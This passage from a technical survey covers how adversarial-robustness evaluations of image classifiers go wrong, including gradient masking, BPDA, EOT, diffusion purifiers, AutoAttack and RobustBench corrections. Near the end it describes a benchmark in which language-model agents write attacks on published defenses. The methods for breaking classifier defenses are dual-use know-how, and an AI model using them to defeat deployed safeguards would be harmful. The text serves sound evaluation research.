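With this reply, the conjecture holds on those networks but is less useful. An evaluation with a few restarts would still have overestimated their robustness, and the evaluator wouldn't have known how many more to add.

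The advantage of random search also seems to depend on the dataset. When Zhang and colleagues ran Square Attack for much longer than usual on their hard images, it found adversarial examples for 7 of the 663 MNIST images and none of the 2,537 CIFAR-10 images. This may be partly because MNIST's $\varepsilon$ is much larger, so a random change can move a pixel much farther.

### Other attacks that use gradients

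Exact search and random search give reason to doubt that attackers have to use gradients. Testing directly whether PGD is the strongest attack that uses only gradients means looking for another such attack that beats it.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes such a case. The target was a defense that combines several CIFAR-10 networks, with an L∞ limit of 0.01. The original evaluation had reported 48.4% accuracy. Tripling PGD's step size lowered it to 26%, and three runs of 250 steps per image lowered it to 7%. The researchers then switched to a gradient attack by Wieland Brendel and colleagues, which starts from a misclassified image far outside the limit and follows the boundary between right and wrong answers back toward the original image. Twenty steps lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack on the images still classified correctly lowered it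 to 0%.

The starting images for this attack came from PGD with a limit of 0.15, fifteen times the real limit. The attack therefore succeeded by approaching the threat set from outside, which PGD normally can't do because its projection keeps it inside the set. Three runs are also few by the standards of PGD's defenders, and more runs might have fooled the classifier on some of the remaining images.

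On most networks, better gradient attacks make a smaller difference. The conjugate-gradient attack ACG usually beat APGD by about a point or less. Changing the loss usually gains a few points, though it gains much more on some defenses.

Whether these results refute the conjecture depends on what we count as PGD. If PGD means one fixed attack, such as 20 sign steps on cross-entropy from a single random start, many gradient attacks are stronger. If it means any projected gradient method, with any loss, step size and number of restarts, then most of the stronger attacks are versions of PGD. This makes the conjecture much harder to refute, but to claim that a network "resists PGD", we would have to test the network against all of those versions.

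## When gradients mislead the attack

More steps, more restarts and better losses help only if the gradient contains useful information about where the loss is high. A classifier has masked gradients if adversarial examples exist within the limit but its gradients don't lead an attack to them. Two examples discussed earlier are the ImageNet network trained on one-step attacks and networks with logits so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero.

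Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the design of a defense, as opposed to masking that a network learns in training. They describe three forms, which are the first three rows of this table:

| Cause | What PGD computes | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| An operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding | A gradient that is zero or wrong | A substitute derivative |
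| Randomness in the classifier | A different gradient at every call | Averaging many gradients |
| Very deep or iterative computation | A gradient that vanishes, explodes or doesn't fit in memory | Recomputing it piece by piece, or a change of variables |
| A jagged loss surface | A correct gradient that leads to a low nearby peak | A different loss, larger steps or more starts |

### A staircase

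Suppose a classifier rounds its input. Let $a$ be the change to one pixel, between −1 and 1, and let the loss $s(a)$ be $a$ rounded down to a multiple of 0.25. The loss is constant between jumps, so its derivative there is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. If the classifier is wrong when $s(a)$ is at least 0.75, PGD succeeds from one random start in eight, which is no better than guessing.

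A harder version is $2s(a) - a$. The staircase still rises overall, from −1 at the left end to 1 at the right, but each stair now slopes downward. The derivative is −1 everywhere except at the jumps, so PGD moves steadily to the wrong end, and counting zero gradient entries would not detect the problem.

Here are four ways to estimate the slope at $a = 0.1$. The averages are over random points in an interval 0.25 wide.

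| Estimate | $s(a)$ | $2s(a) - a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact derivative | 0 | −1 |
| Average of nearby derivatives | 0 | −1 |
| Slope of the average nearby loss | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative with $s'(a)$ replaced by 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging derivatives doesn't help because all the increase in loss happens at the jumps, which no derivative includes. Averaging loss values does include them, which is one reason attacks that use only loss values can beat PGD on discontinuous models. A real example is k-WTA, a CIFAR-10 network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Croce and Hein measured 39.99% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 20.44% under the gradient-free Square Attack. AutoAttack's boundary attack, which also needs gradients, left accuracy at 79.28%, the same as with no attack.

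### Substitute derivatives

The last row of the staircase table shows backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), named by Athalye and colleagues. The attack runs the real classifier forward, but during backpropagation it replaces the troublesome operation's derivative with that of a similar smooth function. If a defense preprocesses images with a function $g$ that changes them little, the simplest substitute is the identity. The attack then computes the classifier's gradient at $g(x)$ and applies it to $x$. Using the substitute in the forward pass as well made the attack many times weaker or useless. Each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

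Thermometer encoding, a defense by Jacob Buckman and colleagues, applies a step function to each pixel value. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, so small changes to a pixel usually have no effect. Their own attack left a CIFAR-10 network with 50% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. Athalye and colleagues replaced each step with a ramp in the backward pass and lowered accuracy to 0%. The accuracy of a version with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had apparently learned to resist only the weak attack used in its training.

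This was one of nine defenses in their study, all from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. "Completely" slightly overstates the result, since one of the six kept 9% accuracy and another was a detection method that its designers hadn't intended as a defense. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two defenses that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients.

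### Averaging gradients over randomness

Some defenses resize the image at random or switch off random parts of the network. A single gradient then describes one random draw, which the classifier will not repeat. The repair, called expectation over transformation (EOT), is to raise the average loss by averaging $n$ gradients at the same point:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y),$$

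where $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are independent random draws. Suppose one pixel's gradient averages 0.1, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. A single gradient has the right sign 54% of the time. An average of 20 has it 67% of the time, and an average of 128 has it 87% of the time.

Cihang Xie and colleagues defended an ImageNet network by randomly resizing and padding each image. The strongest attack they tried used a small fixed set of resizing patterns and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on the full range of patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack using expectation over transformation (EOT) and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

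Croce and Hein attacked randomized defenses with APGD, averaging 20 gradients per step. For ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, accuracy fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3% with adversarial training and from 40.8% to 18.2% without it. The accuracy of an ensemble of noisy networks fell less, from a reported 51.48% to 45.56%. The original evaluations differed in other ways, so averaging may not account for the whole drop.

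Averaging isn't always necessary. JEM, a classifier by Will Grathwohl and colleagues that also models the distribution of images, can refine an input with several noisy steps before classifying it. Croce and Hein attacked the version without refinement, using ordinary gradients and five starts, and reused the same images on the other versions:

| Refinement steps | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the reused attack |
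|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 6.36% |
| 1 | 41.8% | 8.15% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 9.92% |

Refinement added at most 3.6 points of robustness, although it had seemed to add 27.8. Most of the reported gain came from making the classifier harder to attack directly.

### The logit-pairing case

A network can mask its gradients without rounding or randomness. In 2018, Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which adds a penalty to the training loss when an image and its adversarial version have different logits. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks with $\varepsilon = 16/255$, compared with 1.5% for Mądry's method.

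In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the released adversarial logit pairing model. The evaluation code ran 20 steps of PGD by default, and raising this to 100 lowered accuracy substantially. With up to 1,000 steps, a targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. In plots, the loss surface around some images was bumpier than in an ordinary network, so PGD needed more steps but still succeeded. The model's designers accepted the result for the released model but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased models.

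Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, also examined two cheaper methods from the same paper, which need no adversarial examples in training. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of different unaltered images similar, and logit squeezing keeps all logits small. These are their results on 1,000 MNIST images, with $\varepsilon = 76.5$ on the 0–255 scale:

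| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55, one start | 200 steps of 50, one start | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| ALP | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

For the two low-compute methods, the longer attack with larger steps removed about half of the apparent robustness, and restarts removed nearly all the rest. On some images, only a few of the 10,000 runs reached a high loss.

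ALP itself did better. On MNIST it roughly matched adversarial training, and on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 16/255$ its accuracy under the strongest attack was 10.7%, versus 7.3% for a network trained on an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial images. But on Tiny ImageNet, the accuracy of a model released by ALP's designers fell from 31.8% under a ten-step attack to 10.0% under 400 steps and 3.6% with 100 starts. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether ALP's remaining advantage was real or came from a distorted loss surface.

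All of these networks have derivatives almost everywhere, so differentiability is a weak safeguard against misleading gradients. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a top-k selection like the one in k-WTA with a differentiable mask to avoid gradient masking. Their module raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20-step PGD, but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under the stronger attacks in AutoAttack, a gain about two-thirds smaller.

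### Purifying images with diffusion models

Iterative defenses have produced some of the largest errors. If each of 1,000 operations multiplies the gradient by 0.9, together they scale it by about $10^{-46}$, which rounds to zero in single precision, while a multiplier of 1.1 scales it by about $10^{41}$, which is too large to represent. One repair is a change of variables. If a defense maps every image to one that a generator can produce, the attack can search over the generator's inputs instead of differentiating through the mapping.

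A diffusion model is a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. DiffPure, a defense from 2022, adds noise to the input, uses a diffusion model to remove it and classifies the result. The hope is that the adversarial change disappears with the noise. Storing every intermediate calculation for backpropagation takes too much memory, so researchers have used several shortcuts:

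- BPDA with the identity skips the purifier in the backward pass.
- The adjoint method solves a second equation backward through the process, which needs little memory but depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver.
- A surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory.
- Checkpointing stores only the intermediate images and recomputes each step when backpropagation reaches it. This gives the exact gradient for about twice the computing time.

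Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, and Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Every attack in this table is PGD with 20 averaged gradients:

| Gradient through the purifier | Study | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
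| BPDA with the identity | Du and colleagues | 86.08% |
| Adjoint method | Lee and Kim | 74.38% |
| Surrogate process | Lee and Kim | 46.84% |
| Exact, by checkpointing | Du and colleagues | 41.76% |

Each study used about 510 images, which gives a standard error of about two points, so the surrogate process may be nearly as good as the exact gradient. The other two shortcuts overestimate robustness by more than 30 points. BPDA works on the staircase because the staircase's output follows its input on average. A purifier is built to remove small changes, so assuming that they pass through unchanged gives the attack a poor direction. Lee and Kim found the same problem with GDMP, another diffusion purifier, whose accuracy was 75.59% under BPDA but 24.06% under an attack that used a surrogate process.

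The most extreme case is a purifier that runs 1,500 noisy steps guided by an energy-based model, a network that assigns low values to realistic images. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps. The original evaluation used BPDA and reported 54.9% accuracy, which the exact gradient lowered to 6.08%. Du and colleagues had retrained the model with a smoother activation function, but the retrained version still had 49.8% accuracy under BPDA, so the exact gradient explains most of the drop. Hill co-wrote both the defense and the attack.

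Exact gradients are also easy to get wrong. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (*DiffBreak*, 2024) found errors in earlier checkpointing code, including time steps that differed slightly between the forward and backward passes. Some code ignored the guidance that certain purifiers take from the original image.

*TARO* (2026) explains that differentiating through a purifier that runs its own optimization requires second derivatives. Suppose the purifier takes one step, $z = x - \eta U'(x)$, to lower an energy $U$. The true derivative of $z$ is $1 - \eta U''(x)$. With $\eta = 1$ and $U''(x) = 1.5$, this is −0.5, so a small increase in $x$ lowers $z$. Software that treats $U'(x)$ as a constant computes 1 instead, which has the wrong sign.

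### What counts as a success against a random purifier

A purifier's random noise also affects how to judge the finished image. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times. Accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% when they purified each attacked image once, and 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33% when they averaged over 50 purifications. Averaging makes the result more consistent because it amplifies the majority outcome. If an image fools the classifier on 60% of draws of the noise, a majority vote over 51 draws is wrong about 93% of the time.

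Kassis and colleagues count an attack as successful if any one of several purifications fails, because a real attacker can often submit the same image again. They averaged up to 128 gradients per step, and robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. This is consistent with the 41.76% in the table, since repeated draws give each image more chances to fool the classifier. The any-draw rule measures the risk from repeated submissions, while averaging over draws evaluates a defense that purifies many copies and combines the results. They recommend such a defense, with a majority vote, and found that it kept some robustness to norm-bounded attacks.

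The best attack may depend on this choice. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients over all the random draws can weaken an attack. If half of the draws have a gradient of 1 and the other half −1, the average is zero, although moving either way would fool the classifier on some draws. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable draws. Kassis and colleagues reply that the DiffHammer code computes incorrect gradients, and that standard attacks with correct gradients do better. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says the proper treatment of randomness is still under debate.

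Weaker methods remain in use because stronger ones require more computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) needed two A100 graphics processors for two days to attack a purifier with just nine diffusion steps, and found a worst-case accuracy of 14.1%. In January 2026, *NADD* (2026) tested a new purifier with surrogate gradients and 20 averaged samples. In October, *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) still used BPDA with averaging because full backpropagation required too much computation. Judging by results on images, this approach could greatly overstate the defense's robustness.

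### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list several results that suggest masked gradients. Each is informative when it appears, but its absence proves little.

If a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, the multi-step attack has probably become stuck, although its steps may just be too small to reach the perturbation limit. On the flat staircase, both attacks fail equally, so comparing them is uninformative.

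**If a gradient-free attack beats a gradient attack**, the gradient attack has missed adversarial examples. Misleading gradients can cause this, but so can poor settings. Mosbach and colleagues ran SPSA, which estimates a gradient from loss values at random nearby points. It beat the default PGD attack on all seven MNIST networks trained with some defense, including the adversarially trained ones. SPSA still left logit squeezing with 54.1% accuracy, when the true figure was at most 5.0%. Square Attack also beat gradient attacks on adversarially trained MNIST networks.

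If accuracy stays above zero with no limit on how much the image can change, the attack is failing, because an attacker who can turn any image into any other can always fool the classifier. The attack's estimate of robust accuracy at a small $\varepsilon$ may still be good, since gradients can be useful close to the original image and useless far from it.

**If more steps make no difference**, the attack may still have stopped short of the highest loss, as with the loss plateaus described earlier. Where a staircase function is flat, the attack stops immediately. An improvement from more steps is more informative, because it proves that the shorter attack was too weak.

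*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) applies two of these checks to diffusion purifiers for AI agents that read web pages. Extending the attack to 180 steps and adding a run of APGD lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 for another, so the original attack on the second had not converged. At $\varepsilon = 128/255$, where an attacker could turn the whole page gray, accuracy was still 30% and 35%. Unless an agent could do that well by guessing, the attack was still missing adversarial examples. But the tests used only 20 and 10 pages.

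### Automated checks

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such signs into six tests that software can run on each image:

| Problem | Test | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | Substitute derivative |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Averaging over noise |
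| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that fails | Return the best image |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a simplified model but not the real defense | Attack the whole defense |
| Unreachable error | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Different loss |

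In the four most widely used attack libraries, PGD returned its last image even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. This software error, called silent success, discarded a successful attack for 23% of the images when PGD was run against the k-WTA defense.

Pintor and colleagues then repaired the attacks on several defenses already known to be weak, using 100 images for each defense. Accuracy under attack fell from 67% to 9% for k-WTA and from 95% to 1% for a network whose softmax saturated. The tests can't always show how to repair an attack, and finding a better loss or attacking a complete defense still takes human judgment.

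They also tested six published robust classifiers with APGD, and the unlimited attack failed on some images for all six. They concluded that the robustness figures for these models were unreliable, which seems too strong for at least some of them. On the network by Carmon and colleagues, the unlimited attack failed on three or four of ten images, depending on the loss. Yet that network kept 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual limit, and on most networks the stronger attack by Liu and colleagues lowers accuracy barely further than AutoAttack does.

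Pintor and colleagues stress that a stronger attack may succeed even when no test gives a warning. On the sloping staircase, an attack with enough steps would pass the first five tests at most starting points, and only the unlimited attack would reveal the problem.

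## How far the attack's settings move the measured robustness

Improving only the attack while keeping the network fixed shows how much the attack's settings matter. Researchers have done this for years with three adversarially trained networks with public weights. Mądry's group trained two of them, and the third is the CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES.

### Three fixed networks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *MNIST challenge*, invited researchers to attack an MNIST network with an L∞ limit of 0.3. They kept the weights secret at first, released them in October 2017 and then opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks. An entry consists of 10,000 altered test images. The organizers ran a script to check that the images were valid and to count how many the network still classified correctly. These are some of the white-box results:

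| Date | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | FGSM | 96.36% |
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, one run | 92.52% |
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
| August 2019 | MultiTargeted | 88.36% |
| January 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% |
| February 2020 | PGD with diversified starts | 88.13% |
| August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

The last of these was still the record when the organizers stopped accepting entries in May 2022. A single PGD run therefore overestimated the network's robustness by at least 4.5 points. Restarts removed 2.9 of those points, and new attacks over nearly four years removed the other 1.6.

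Gowal and colleagues showed that PGD alone could achieve part of this later progress. They kept the budget of 50 runs with 100 steps each, tuned the attack's other settings and lowered accuracy from 89.62% to 89.03%. With 1,800 runs of 1,000 steps, which takes 360 times as much computation, PGD lowered it to 88.21%.

The second network comes from a *CIFAR10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) with the same format and a limit of 8/255. FGSM left it with 55.55% accuracy, one 20-step PGD run with 47.04%, and ten such runs with 45.21%. For TRADES, the starting point is a published figure of 56.53% under 1,000 sign steps. The next table compares the published results with those of Gowal and colleagues, with the total number of gradient steps per image in brackets:

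| Network | Published attack | Tuned PGD, same number of steps | Much larger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 89.62% (5,000) | 89.03% | 88.21% (1,800,000) |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 45.21% (200) | 45.18% | 44.03% (200,000) |
| TRADES, ε = 0.031 | 56.53% (1,000) | 54.05% | 53.07% (180,000) |

The larger attack is PGD on MNIST, MultiTargeted on the TRADES network, and a mixture of the two on the other CIFAR-10 network.

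Tuning made the most difference for TRADES, where it accounted for 2.5 of the 3.5 points. The published attack apparently used all its steps in one long run, while the tuned attack used 20 runs of 50 steps. Gowal and colleagues tuned other settings too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the restarts. On the CIFAR-10 network from the challenge, tuning gained almost nothing, and using a thousand times as many steps gained 1.2 points.

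### Different weights and different limits

Comparisons like these are valid only if every figure refers to the same weights. These are easy to mix up because Mądry's group released two adversarially trained networks for each dataset, one public and one kept secret during the challenge. The leaderboard figures refer to the formerly secret networks. Gowal and colleagues used these for their leaderboard results, but used the public CIFAR-10 network to study the effect of restarts and target classes.

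The group's original paper reports 45.8% accuracy for its CIFAR-10 network under 20 steps of PGD, while the leaderboard reports 47.04% with the same loss, limit and number of steps. On MNIST, the figures for a single 100-step run are 91.8% and 92.52%. The two sources most likely tested networks with different weights. The CIFAR-10 gap of 1.2 points is about as large as the whole improvement in attacks from 45.21% to 44.03%, so someone who confused the two networks could see progress in attacks where there was none, or miss real progress.

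The limit also varies. The TRADES figures use $\varepsilon = 0.031$, or about 7.9/255, slightly below the usual 8/255. The network's accuracy is 84.92% without an attack and about 53% at 0.031. If accuracy fell linearly between these two points, raising the limit by 0.0004 to 8/255 would lower it by about 0.4 points. RobustBench marks networks tested at 0.031 with a note but ranks them together with those tested at 8/255. In its April 2026 ranking, the TRADES network was 0.24 points ahead of the network two places below it, which was tested at 8/255, so a test at equal limits might reverse their order.

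Even the published starting points differ between papers. Gowal and colleagues give 56.53% for TRADES, and Croce and Hein give 56.43%.

### AutoAttack

The large attacks in the table are too expensive for routine use, and tuning an attack for each new defense takes skill. Croce and Hein observed that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They designed AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

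| Attack | Runs per image | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 1 | 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 9, one per target class | 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | 9, one per target class | 100 steps |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries |

The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the prediction, rather than the highest loss within a fixed limit. At each step, it approximates the decision boundary with a flat surface and moves toward a point on that surface close to the original image.

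Square Attack, the random search described earlier, uses only the model's output scores, so misleading gradients can't affect it.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks finds an adversarial example within the limit. The nine target classes cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet.

AutoAttack needs about 7,800 forward passes and 1,900 backward passes for an image that survives all its attacks. APGD uses one of each per step, FAB uses two forward passes and one backward pass per step, and Square Attack uses only forward passes. AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 44.04% on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network and 53.08% on the TRADES network. Both figures are within 0.01 points of the results from the much larger attacks in the earlier table, which used about a hundred times as many backward passes. On the MNIST network it lowered accuracy to 88.50%,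 half a point above the final record. Gowal and colleagues had found that attacks on this network need many restarts, and AutoAttack uses very few.

For classifiers with random components, Croce and Hein left FAB out of AutoAttack because the images it produces lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo the attack. They also shortened Square Attack to 1,000 iterations because each iteration averages over 20 forward passes.

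On many networks, most of AutoAttack's strength comes from targeted APGD. For a CIFAR-10 network that Carmon and colleagues trained with extra unlabeled data, accuracy was 59.54% under targeted APGD and 59.53% under all four attacks, a difference of one image. The other attacks are a safeguard for unusual networks. Each attack failed badly on at least one of the deterministic networks tested. In the worst cases, accuracy was 59 percentage points higher under FAB than under the best attack, and 70 points higher under Square Attack.

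Combining attacks also lowers measured accuracy when they break different images. For one version of a defense called bilateral adversarial training, accuracy was 33.61% under targeted APGD and 31.19% under FAB, but 29.35% under AutoAttack, which includes both.

### Testing 49 published models again

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, 43 of them trained for L∞ limits and six for L2. In all but one case, they found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight.

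The exception was a CIFAR-10 network by Chongli Qin and colleagues, who had reported a robust accuracy of 52.81%. AutoAttack gave 52.84%. They had tested their network with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 steps per image. A thorough evaluation with a version of PGD can therefore match AutoAttack, but it takes much more computation.

Reported robust accuracy fell by 2 to 5 percentage points for most CIFAR-10 networks with standard adversarial training. Other defenses lost nearly all of their robust accuracy. One MNIST defense fell from a reported 64.25% to 0%, and a CIFAR-10 defense that constrains a network's hidden features fell from 32.32% to 0.28%.

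The difference isn't simply between adversarial training and everything else. The next table has the five CIFAR-10 networks with the highest published figures at 8/255, followed by Mądry's network for comparison:

| Network | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral training, version 1 | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 26.93% |
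| Extra unlabeled data | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral training, version 2 | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 29.35% |
| Mądry's | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |

Four of the five networks with the best published robustness figures turned out to be less robust than Mądry's 2017 network. Feature scattering and bilateral training were also described by their designers as forms of adversarial training, so a training method's name is a poor guide to how well its published figure will hold up.

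In the table, the large drops on the four networks that collapsed came from the targeted attack, which uses a different loss. APGD with cross-entropy would not have improved on the published figures for those networks, even though it adapts its own step size. Targeted APGD also did better across all 49 models, beating the published result on 45, compared with 21 for APGD with cross-entropy.

The corrections partly reflect factors other than the attacks. Some of the original papers had tested only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain some models because the original weights were unavailable. The size of a correction also depends on which published figure is used. For Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein used the single-run result of 47.04%, which gives a correction of 3 points. The correction is 1.2 points if measured from the 45.21% already on the leaderboard, which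 was obtained with ten restarts.

### Where the leaderboard stands

RobustBench tests every entry with AutoAttack, so differences between its entries mostly reflect the models rather than their designers' choice of attack. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network had 73.71% robust accuracy, nearly 30 points more than Mądry's network, which ranked 79th. Corrections of a few points can't explain a gap that large, but they can easily reorder neighboring entries, many of which are only a few tenths of a point apart.

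On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, the top model on RobustBench had 42.67% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A newer attack called MALT lowered this to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy known for each model under any attack. For 16 of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries, this figure was lower than AutoAttack's. For 11 of those, adding MultiTargeted lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 points. A twelfth, which combines two networks, fell by 0.37 points.

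The remaining four fell by 2 to 11 points. The largest drop was for k-WTA, from 18.50% to 7.40%, when an evaluator used 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD. The other three each add a component to a network that someone else had already trained. RobustBench lists those original networks separately, so one can check whether the component helped. A fourth example comes from the CIFAR-100 leaderboard:

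| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first CIFAR-10 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all four cases, the component seemed to add 1 to 5 points under AutoAttack, but under the best known attack, the network with the component was less robust than the original.

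The successful attacks were simple. MeanSparse removes small deviations of a network's internal features from their average, which leaves the output flat in places, like the staircase in the previous section. Evaluators therefore ran APGD with a substitute derivative. The neural ODE block passes features through a differential equation. Evaluators also tested the modified network on images computed by running APGD on the original network, and many of them fooled it.

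These cases are the strongest argument against treating AutoAttack as a final test. Its settings are public and never change, so a defense can score well by interfering with those particular attacks, whether or not its designers intended this. RobustBench has a column for AutoAttack results that may be unreliable, which flags k-WTA and the neural ODE network but none of the three MeanSparse networks. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack.

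### Attacks that beat AutoAttack

Stronger attacks lower measured accuracy much less on ordinary adversarially trained networks. Xie and colleagues combined their probability margin attack with targeted APGD and tested the combination on 29 of the highest-ranked RobustBench networks. Accuracy on every network was 0.02 to 0.15 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack, and the combined attack took about a quarter of the running time.

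They then combined 17 attacks on ten CIFAR-10 networks. On nine of them, the combination lowered accuracy by 0.07 to 0.18 points more than AutoAttack did. The accuracy of the tenth, a classifier that mixes the outputs of two networks, fell by 0.99 points, from 68.06% to 67.07%. RobustBench still listed 68.06% as this classifier's best known accuracy in April 2026, so its column of best known results does not cover every published attack.

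If these results are right, AutoAttack's known error on a conventional network is usually below 0.2 points. The true error may be larger, since all 17 attacks could miss the same adversarial examples.

The more common complaint about AutoAttack is that it is slow. Xie and colleagues note that running it often takes longer than training the model, which encourages researchers to shorten the attack.

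### What shortcuts cost

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, the 2026 study that cut APGD from 100 steps to 40, also left out FAB and used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. The author's estimate that this raised accuracies by about 0.5 points is roughly right for three of the four CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network trained by | Shortened test | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 74.1% | 73.71% |
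| Wang and colleagues | 71.3% | 70.69% |
| Cui and colleagues | 67.7% | 67.73% |
| Jia and colleagues | 58.0% | 57.61% |

Running fewer steps and fewer attacks can only raise the measured accuracy, but using 2,500 of the 10,000 test images can move it either way, typically by about 0.8 points at these accuracies. This sampling error is larger than most of the gaps in the table, so the comparison can't show how much the missing 60 steps raised the measured accuracy.

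The study adds a new final classifier to existing networks and compares each network with and without it, under the same settings and on the same images, so part of the error cancels. With the new classifier, the measured accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 network rose from 74.1% to 76.4%.

An error of half a point would not account for that gain. A more serious concern is that the new classifier has discontinuous outputs, and that the components added to other networks in the RobustBench examples also seemed to help at first. To address this, the study attacks the original classifier and a smoothed version of the new one, transfers the resulting images to the new classifier, and runs Square Attack. This is a much better test than AutoAttack alone, but a single set of substitute attacks can't rule out a stronger one.

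### AI agents that write attacks

AutoAttack can be automatic because it uses the same attacks on every model. Adapting an attack to an unusual defense still takes an expert's time, and researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can do this. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, a language-model agent tries to break published defenses using their papers and code. A program can then check whether the agent's images stay within the limit and fool the classifier.

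The agent that did best on simplified, exercise-style defenses broke 75% of them, but only 13% of the defenses in real research code. An agent with a different model broke 54% of the simplified defenses and 21% of the real ones. These gaps suggest that much of the difficulty comes from working with messy research code, in addition to devising the attack. AI agents have become far better at software tasks since early 2025, so these rates probably understate what current agents can do.

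A successful agent would make it cheap to give each new defense its own attack, which a fixed test can't do.

### What a paper needs to report

Even a detailed label can be incomplete. The leaderboard entry "20-step PGD on the cross-entropy loss with 10 random restarts" does not give the step size. For a robust accuracy to be comparable with another, a paper should state:

- The exact weights tested, ideally as a downloadable file with a checksum. Mądry's group published a checksum for each of its secret networks before releasing the weights, so anyone could later confirm that they had the right file.
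- The norm, the exact value of $\varepsilon$ and the range of valid pixel values. The limit should be a fraction such as 8/255, or have enough digits to distinguish it from 0.031.
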